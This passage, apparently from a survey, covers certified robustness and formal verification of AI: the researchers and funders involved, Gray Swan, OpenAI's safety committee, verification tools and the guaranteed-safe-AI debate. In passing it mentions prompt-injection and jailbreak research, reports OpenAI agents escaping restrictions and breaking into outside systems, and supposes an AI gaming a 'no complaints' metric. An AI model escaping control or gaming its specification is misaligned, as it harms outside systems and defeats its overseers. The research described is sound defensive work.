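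Matt Fredrikson works on both subjects. The bibliography *Matt Fredrikson* lists his 2021 papers, including the one on GloRo networks and another on certifying local robustness. In 2026 he coauthored the LipNeXt paper on certified image classifiers and, in March, a study of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The study draws on a large public competition and appears in Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Matt Fredrikson*, Fredrikson argues in his research statement that traditional reasoning about program correctness is of limited help when a trained model faces adversaries.

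Aditi Raghunathan trained networks with semidefinite bounds as a doctoral student at Stanford. Schmidt Sciences' profile of her as a 2022 fellow, *Aditi Raghunathan*, describes her interest as "building robust ML systems with guarantees". By April 2026, a Princeton University biography (2026) described her as studying the failures of frontier models and using the findings to develop methods that make models robust and safe, but did not mention guarantees. Her recent papers include one on attacks against agents that handle both text and images, according to ML Anthology's *Raghunathan, Aditi*. She has also identified ways in which AI systems become less reliable in practice even as their benchmark scores improve, according to Schmidt Sciences' *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?* (2025).

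Researchers' papers are better evidence of a change in direction than their biographies, which they write partly to attract funders and audiences. Kolter's and Raghunathan's papers show the same change as their biographies. Fredrikson has taken up the new subject while continuing to work on the old one.

### Proofs for physical systems

Three other Carnegie Mellon researchers have focused on neural networks that control or guide machines. André Platzer, who works in automated reasoning, develops the logic behind the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and in 2025 he and his colleagues applied the prover to neural car controllers. Changliu Liu's group verifies neural barrier functions and maintains the toolbox ModelVerification.jl. Corina Păsăreanu, who also works at NASA Ames, has estimated failure risks for aircraft that steer by camera.

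The university also has a centre for more speculative questions, CoRe Safe AI. Its *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* describes the centre's aim as identifying safety problems that are not yet visible in current systems but that researchers should expect in future ones.

### Where the methods went

Eric Wong, who developed the convex bound with Kolter, finished his doctorate in 2020 and has been an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania since 2022. In his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), Wong credits himself with "the first provable defenses" against adversarial examples, though Raghunathan and her Stanford colleagues published theirs at about the same time.

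The last two papers on certifying classifiers in Wong's publication list date from 2022. One splits the verification problem into smaller parts, and the other certifies image classifiers against altered patches. Later entries include the SmoothLLM defence; the PAIR attack, which uses one chat model to jailbreak another; and JailbreakBench, a standard test of attacks and defences. Wong still works on certificates, but he now applies them mostly to explanations. A 2023 paper, for example, guarantees the stability of methods that identify which parts of an input influenced a prediction.

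Huan Zhang took the work on verifiers from Carnegie Mellon to Illinois. Ladner and colleagues list Drexel, Duke, RWTH Aachen and the University of California, Los Angeles, as the other institutions behind α,β-CROWN. Alexander Robey developed SmoothLLM as a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, then joined Carnegie Mellon as a postdoctoral researcher under Kolter.

### Who pays for the research

Bosch, the German engineering company, had close ties to the early work on certificates. Bosch Center for AI's *Zico Kolter* lists Kolter as chief scientist of AI research at its Pittsburgh site. Wong worked for the centre in 2019 and 2020, when he built a network that estimates fuel injection quantities in truck engines and proved a limit on its worst-case error under conservative assumptions about sensor noise. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a speaker biography from 2025, still called Kolter a chief expert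 at Bosch. In September of that year, Qualcomm (2025) wrote that he "has served" in the role, which suggests that he had left it.

Wong's public and philanthropic funding is documented in the most detail. The National Science Foundation awarded him $675,000 over five years for certified explanations. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, awarded him $450,000 over two years for evaluating the risks of generative AI. He also shares with other researchers five grants worth $19.45 million in total. The largest, $6.85 million from the US health research agency ARPA-H, is for safe and explainable medical decisions. Amazon contributed $70,000 and computing time for research on attacks through prompts.

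At Carnegie Mellon, Kolter joined Schmidt's $10 million AI Safety Science programme to work on attacks. Raghunathan's funders have included Schmidt Futures, Apple, Google and Open Philanthropy, according to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds the centre for conceptual research. Public money therefore still supports work on certificates, at least for explanations, but much of the private and philanthropic funding goes to finding failures in current models.

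### Gray Swan

Gray Swan sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems. Fredrikson, its chief executive, and Kolter, its chief scientist, are co-founders. In May 2026 the company raised $40 million from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona, as Link (2026) announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*. One of its products blocks dangerous behaviour as it happens, and another automatically attacks a customer's models before release. Gray Swan trains both on attacks from its public Arena, which has more than 15,000 participants.

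The company and the university groups share members. Andy Zou, the lead author of the circuit-breaker paper, was Gray Swan's chief technology officer while he was a doctoral student of both Kolter and Fredrikson, according to AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou* (2025). The two professors were therefore supervising a business partner's thesis. Robey is also affiliated with the company.

These ties bring access that few academics have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use Gray Swan's platform, and its evaluations are cited in 11 recent system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. But the company also profits when customers believe that AI is insecure and that its products help. In its announcement, the company calls every AI deployment "an open attack surface until proven otherwise". Outside tests are therefore especially valuable. Schwinn, an outside researcher, showed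 that circuit breakers were weaker against the strongest attackers than first reported.

### Kolter's role at OpenAI

Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. Critics had objected that the committee was mostly insiders. The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024) expected his appointment to help address that criticism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee later that year.

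The committee can delay or stop a release. Its position became more formal when OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, according to O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a condition of the reorganisation. He sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. He is not a member of the company's own board, but may attend its meetings as an observer. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

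Kolter's other roles create possible conflicts of interest. He co-founded Gray Swan, whose platform OpenAI uses, and Gray Swan's evaluations may be part of the evidence his committee considers when deciding whether to block a model's release. He is also a director of the chipmaker Qualcomm, which was "powering OpenAI's first push into hardware", according to the headline of a May 2026 Fortune article by Eva Roytburg. Nothing in the public record shows that these interests affected a decision, but outsiders could hardly tell, because Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

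When Kolter joined OpenAI's board, he told Bloomberg that "part of my value is being deeply involved and integrated in research". Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, called him a good choice and was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire its own staff. Calvin also warned that the commitments might not be carried out. His comments were about OpenAI's governance, not Gray Swan.

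The committee came under more pressure in 2026. By September, AI agents at OpenAI had escaped their restrictions and broken into outside computer systems. Sizov (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report in a Ukrainian outlet that month, wrote that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He urged outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

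Christiano also advises the US government on AI. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in this role he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement gave no similar terms for Kolter's work at Gray Swan, but it was about Christiano and might not have covered them.

In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating.

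### Groups elsewhere

Several of the groups below represent the possible values in a network as zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …, with every e between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each g is a fixed direction. Nodes that depend on the same input share the same e, so their changes can cancel, which intervals do not allow. If x is e₁, then −x is −e₁, and a zonotope gives exactly 0 for their sum, while intervals give −2 to 2. A star set also allows linear constraints on the e values. By splitting cases, a tool can use star sets to describe a ReLU network's outputs exactly.

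The people in the table are examples, not full membership lists.

| Group | People | Main method | Tools or recent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Huan Zhang, Xiangru Zhong | Linear bounds with case splitting | α,β-CROWN |
| Stony Brook | Stanley Bak, Doug Wehbe | Bounds, star sets and case splitting | Vibecheck, nnenum |
| CEA List, near Paris | Augustin Lemesle | Zonotopes with case splitting | PyRAT |
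| George Mason | ThanhVu Nguyen, Hai Duong | Satisfiability solving with bounds | NeuralSAT, ReluSplitter |
| Vanderbilt | Taylor Johnson, Samuel Sasaki | Star sets | NNV, n2v |
| TU Munich | Matthias Althoff, Tobias Ladner | Zonotopes, including for control loops | CORA |
| Kent | Elena Botoeva, Max Peeperkorn | Linear bounds with case splitting | Bright |
| New South Wales | Yulei Sui, Guanqin Zhang | Case splitting combined with testing | ACT |
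| Stanford and Hebrew University | Clark Barrett, Guy Katz | Satisfiability solving | Reluplex, Marabou |
| ETH Zurich | Martin Vechev | Certified training and smoothing | Dual smoothing |
| Szeged | Márk Jelasity, Balázs Bánhelyi | Effects of rounding on proofs | Networks that deceive verifiers |

Only the first eight of the eleven groups entered the 2026 competition. Some groups are extending their tools beyond strict proof. For networks too large for its exact methods, for example, the Vanderbilt group offers guarantees that hold only with a stated probability.

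Six of the nine researchers who wrote the competition's 2026 report were also on competing teams, though none was on the winning team, from Illinois. Participants also vote on which benchmarks count in the regular track. The organisers limit the scope for favouritism by running every tool themselves and publishing the benchmarks and results. In 2026 they also published the evaluation software, so readers can rerun the tests.

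### Training and ways in

Most training in certified methods takes place in university groups. Wong listed nine doctoral students in 2025, some of whom he supervised jointly, and he organises a weekly seminar on formal methods and machine learning. At Carnegie Mellon, students interested in AI safety more broadly can join the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, has a profile of Andy Zou on its website.

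The competitions are also open to people outside these groups. David Shriver entered Agate in 2026 without the backing of an institution. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen wrote SuperSimple partly for teaching. The program is short and well documented, and it runs without a commercial licence. Newcomers can test their verifiers on a local copy of the evaluation software before they enter. Gray Swan's Arena offers prize money to people who would rather attack models than prove things about them.

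## The dispute over what can be specified and proved

Some of the researchers who developed certificates have asked whether they are worth having. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues acknowledged that companies were deploying models with known weaknesses and that few had adopted certified defences, but concluded that work on certification should continue. (ℓp is the general name for distances such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞.) The group was mostly from Carnegie Mellon and included Matt Fredrikson and Corina Păsăreanu. A larger argument began the same year over whether proof could make far more capable AI systems safe. Both disputes are mainly about whether researchers are proving the right statement.

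### Are small perturbations worth certifying?

Mangal and colleagues stated three premises behind the research: robust models are desirable, attackers who make only small changes are worth studying, and certificates can end the contest between new attacks and new defences. Critics have mostly objected to the restriction to small changes.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that an attacker could harm only by making changes nobody would notice, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with a worse picture. Spammers write their messages from scratch. Researchers often used the example of a subtly altered stop sign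 that a self-driving car misreads, but an attacker could knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning.

The difference in pixel values between two images is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but can change many pixel values by a lot. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, which was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Changing only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, left the digits readable but reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries and without access to the network.

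An attacker may not need to alter an image, because every classifier mislabels some ordinary ones. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered images, as certified training does, make this "test set attack" easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly dissented, arguing that some errors are much easier than others for an attacker to find and repeat, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. As a rough calculation, if an ordinary network classifies 95% of unaltered photographs correctly and none of the altered ones, and every mistake is equally harmful, the earlier figures for networks trained with AD-CERT imply that a certified network is sure to make fewer mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 20% of the inputs at 2/255, or about 54% at 8/255. Spam filters may face that much hostile input, but spammers do not limit themselves to small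 changes. The thresholds fall if a mistake under attack does far more harm than an ordinary one.

Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can change a picture in any way that preserves its content can also change it slightly, so a network that fails against slight changes is not secure against that attacker. They add that nobody can state formally which pictures mean the same thing. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. The distance between two pictures can at least be defined exactly, and the same methods extend to some other changes, such as rotations, where researchers can limit the angle instead of the change in pixels.

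This logic is sound, but a necessary property may still not be worth a large loss of accuracy. Mangal and colleagues deny that the loss is inevitable, because a well-known proof of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy assumes that classes overlap, so that some inputs have no single right answer. The evidence conflicts on whether robustness to small changes helps against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reported that the best defences against small changes did not seem to help against other attacks, while Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which such defences did help.

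Mangal and colleagues also stated exactly what certified accuracy guarantees about a classifier as a whole. Assume that inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart, and that no change of up to ε alters an input's true class. Then

accuracy under any attack of size up to ε ≥ certified accuracy on unaltered inputs.

No attack within the certified size can change a correct answer that has a certificate, so accuracy under such attacks is at least the share of photographs answered correctly with a certificate. A test set only estimates that share. With 10,000 photographs, a standard statistical bound puts the true share at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. A measured 65.1% therefore supports a claim of at least 63.9% accuracy against every attack of that size.

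The group lists other possible benefits, including models that are easier to interpret and adapt better to new tasks. In studies of vision-based control, more accurate networks gave stronger safety guarantees for the whole system, and networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust.

Records of real attacks could settle much of the dispute if they showed that attackers kept their changes small because larger ones would have failed. Tests could also do so by comparing certified and uncertified networks of equal clean accuracy on changes outside the certified set, such as rotations or dirt on a lens. Gilmer and colleagues found no suitable real case in 2018, and in 2023 Mangal and colleagues still called the practical impact unclear. The case for certifying small changes as a defence against attackers therefore remains weak. Certification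 makes more sense when the inputs are measurements with a known error, as in the fuel-injection network that Eric Wong built at Bosch, because the perturbation set then describes real sensor noise.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed what they called the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Their plan relies on the fact that an AI cannot prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes. Every powerful program would carry a proof that it obeys stated rules. Chips would run only code with such a proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would operate only with a proof of safety. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because a small, simple checker can confirm a proof whatever its source. They expected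 most of these programs to be conventional code, into which AI would translate what neural networks had learned, because they considered the networks themselves too messy to verify.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a more general framework. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Clark Barrett (one of the creators of Reluplex) and Ding Zhao of Carnegie Mellon. A guaranteed safe system needs three components:

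- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it does not.

The braking car in an earlier section has all three: equations of motion, a rule that the distance must never fall below zero, and a theorem prover. The framework also allows weaker guarantees, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using it alongside ordinary testing. It can apply to single outputs as well as whole systems. In that case, the AI proposes an action and a "gatekeeper" lets it through only if it passes the verifier's check, so nobody has to understand how the AI works.

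This can make advanced AI safe in general only if people can specify harm, model the world well enough and find the proof.

### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves acknowledge that it is hard to specify a rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about that person's situation. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Misinformation is just as hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context.

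Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a measure that normally tracks a goal may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if "no complaints" stands in for "no harm", a capable system could meet the specification by making complaints hard to file.

Supporters of the framework reply that a specification can be cautious, forbidding many harmless actions to be sure of excluding the harmful ones. They add that it can cover a whole system even when nobody can specify one of the parts. For instance, a rule against collisions makes sense for a car whose pedestrian detector has no exact specification. They also argue that AI can suggest rules and find cases where two proposed rules conflict, and that some harms, such as gaining access to a computer without valid credentials, are already easy to specify.

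These replies make a good case for proofs about particular harms. For harm in general, one option is to have a trained network classify outputs as harmful or not, but this has the same problem that Mangal and colleagues raised about judging similarity. An attacker, or the AI itself, could search for harmful outputs that the network wrongly approves. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of writing specifications, with help from AI. They set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier ones.

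### Modelling the world

A proof applies to the real world only as far as its model of the world is accurate. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked the design of a computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved properties of the design's logic, and the proof would still have been correct if a defective transistor had caused a crash.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objected that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. They acknowledge a harder problem, that predictions also need data on the present state of whatever the AI might affect. This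 could be a lot of data, since a map of about a millionth of a human brain, published by Google researchers in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes.

The framework does not require a perfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that someone has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, this guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Guarantees over many steps therefore need extremely accurate models, and someone has to estimate ε from observations, which brings back the uncertainties of testing.

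Nobody can predict people in detail, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a range of human behaviour and the proof should cover all of it. This is sound, but if the range includes everything a person might do, it includes misuse of almost any useful output.

They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference is weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a guarantee must cover everything that could follow from an action before anyone takes it. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write a model down, but the model may still be inaccurate.

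Even with an accurate model, users need to know that the proof describes the machine they are using. A buyer cannot easily check that every circuit matches the design, and the user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. This would help against later interference, but buyers would still have to trust the manufacturer or inspect the factory.

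### Finding the proof

Until recently, large proofs took years of expert work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a verified compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, and that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon make such work much easier, and they were right for mathematics and some software.

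In 2026, a team of Claude models wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic reports that the version checked in August has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, most of them machine-written. Under close human supervision, Claude also wrote con-leche, the Lean proof checker described earlier, together with its proof of consistency.

These projects are strong evidence that AI can find long proofs, including proofs about software, but much weaker evidence that people can specify harm or model the world, because theorems have exact statements and programming languages have exact rules. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work in the company's project went into statements and definitions, which people had to review dozens of times. No proof can show that a formal statement matches its intended meaning. Checking this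 for a full cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean.

Verifying software also differs from verifying an AI model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic supported using AI to write verified software. But he said this was no substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who offered such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

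*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, by Panigrahy and Sharan, shows that there are also limits in principle. Under strict mathematical definitions, an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if it is assumed to be accurate, and it has human-level reasoning if it always matches or exceeds human ability. This result does not rule out proofs about less ambitious systems. Developers can choose designs that are easy to verify and accept that the resulting systems will sometimes fail to answer.

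### Proofs from a network's inner workings

Another approach is to work out how a trained network produces its answers and use that explanation to shorten a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers they trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can calculate the exact accuracy of these networks by trying all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs, but trying every input would be impossible for a network with long inputs.

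The networks use a simple method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copy the number that gets the most attention. A proof based on this explanation does not have to check every input, but it must assume that the parts of the network outside the explanation have the worst possible effect. The table shows averages across all 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
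|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the network into three parts and check each | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Separating the network into parts makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. Unlike the image certificates in earlier sections, this guarantee covers the whole input space. The shortest proof in the table loses much more accuracy because the networks contain small irregularities that look like noise. Nobody knows how these irregularities combine, so the proof has to allow for the worst combination, and the possible error grows from one component to the next. One crude bound on them reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%. Large language models have far more components, so the method is a long way from giving useful guarantees for them.

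At present, the method is more useful for testing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to networks that learn a mathematical operation and finds that a better explanation gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model may be easier to understand than a capable network, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

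### A screen for DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA can screen the orders they receive from laboratories. The simplest rule is to refuse any order containing a sequence on a list of dangerous ones. This rule is exact and needs almost no model of biology, so AI could plausibly write the software and prove that it follows the rule. On secure hardware, such a screen would be a real obstacle to misuse. But experts have to compile the list, and the proof gives no protection against dangerous sequences they leave out.

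Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much broader screen, in which an AI verifies that the risk of harmful use of any given sequence is below a set limit. The AI would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence could do in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell they had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some infections do harm for years. Hatfield-Dodds said this kind of proposal would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

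A more cautious rule would allow only sequences that biologists already consider harmless. This would block much of the research for which people order new DNA. Software could provably enforce the rule, but biologists would still need experiments to decide which sequences are harmless, and the proof would not show that they had decided correctly.

### An assistant that sends email

Suppose a software assistant uses a language model to read an employee's email and send replies. A gatekeeper program passes a message to the mail server only if the recipient is in the company directory and no attachment has a confidential label. A computer can check both conditions directly. The gatekeeper is ordinary software, so proving that it enforces the rules is realistic. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so it would hold even if hostile instructions in an incoming email took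 control of the assistant.

The assistant could still copy figures from a confidential file into the text of a message. A stricter rule would prevent this by requiring that, once the assistant has opened a confidential file, it write only to people who have permission to read that file. This rule is also exact, but it would block many harmless messages.

A rule about what a message means is much harder to write. "The meeting has moved to Thursday" passes all of these checks, but if the meeting is still on Wednesday, the recipient may miss it and lose a contract. The gatekeeper could compare the message with a calendar, but the calendar might be out of date. Proving that a message will do no harm would also require a model of the recipient. If the model allows every possible reaction, even a true message could lead to harm and the gatekeeper would have to block everything, but if it allows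 only likely reactions, the guarantee depends on a guess about a person. Proof can limit what the assistant can do, but testing and supervision are still needed to show whether it acts well within those limits.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, initially under Dalrymple (known as davidad). The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

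In November 2025 ARIA dropped a planned phase in which a dedicated team would have developed specialised machine-learning abilities. ARIA (2025) said it now expected many of these abilities to arrive soon by default. It moved the £18 million for this work to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the change of leadership that followed and a shift towards applications.

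The new director is Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework. In her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents, as well as code on millions of Android devices.

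Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because many of its requirements have exact definitions. The plan also covers power grids, supply chains and clinical trials, which are much harder to model. One proposed kind of specification would limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check. The programme is therefore funding tools that help reviewers find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. One open problem she lists is how someone who did not produce a proof can know that it applies to the system in use.
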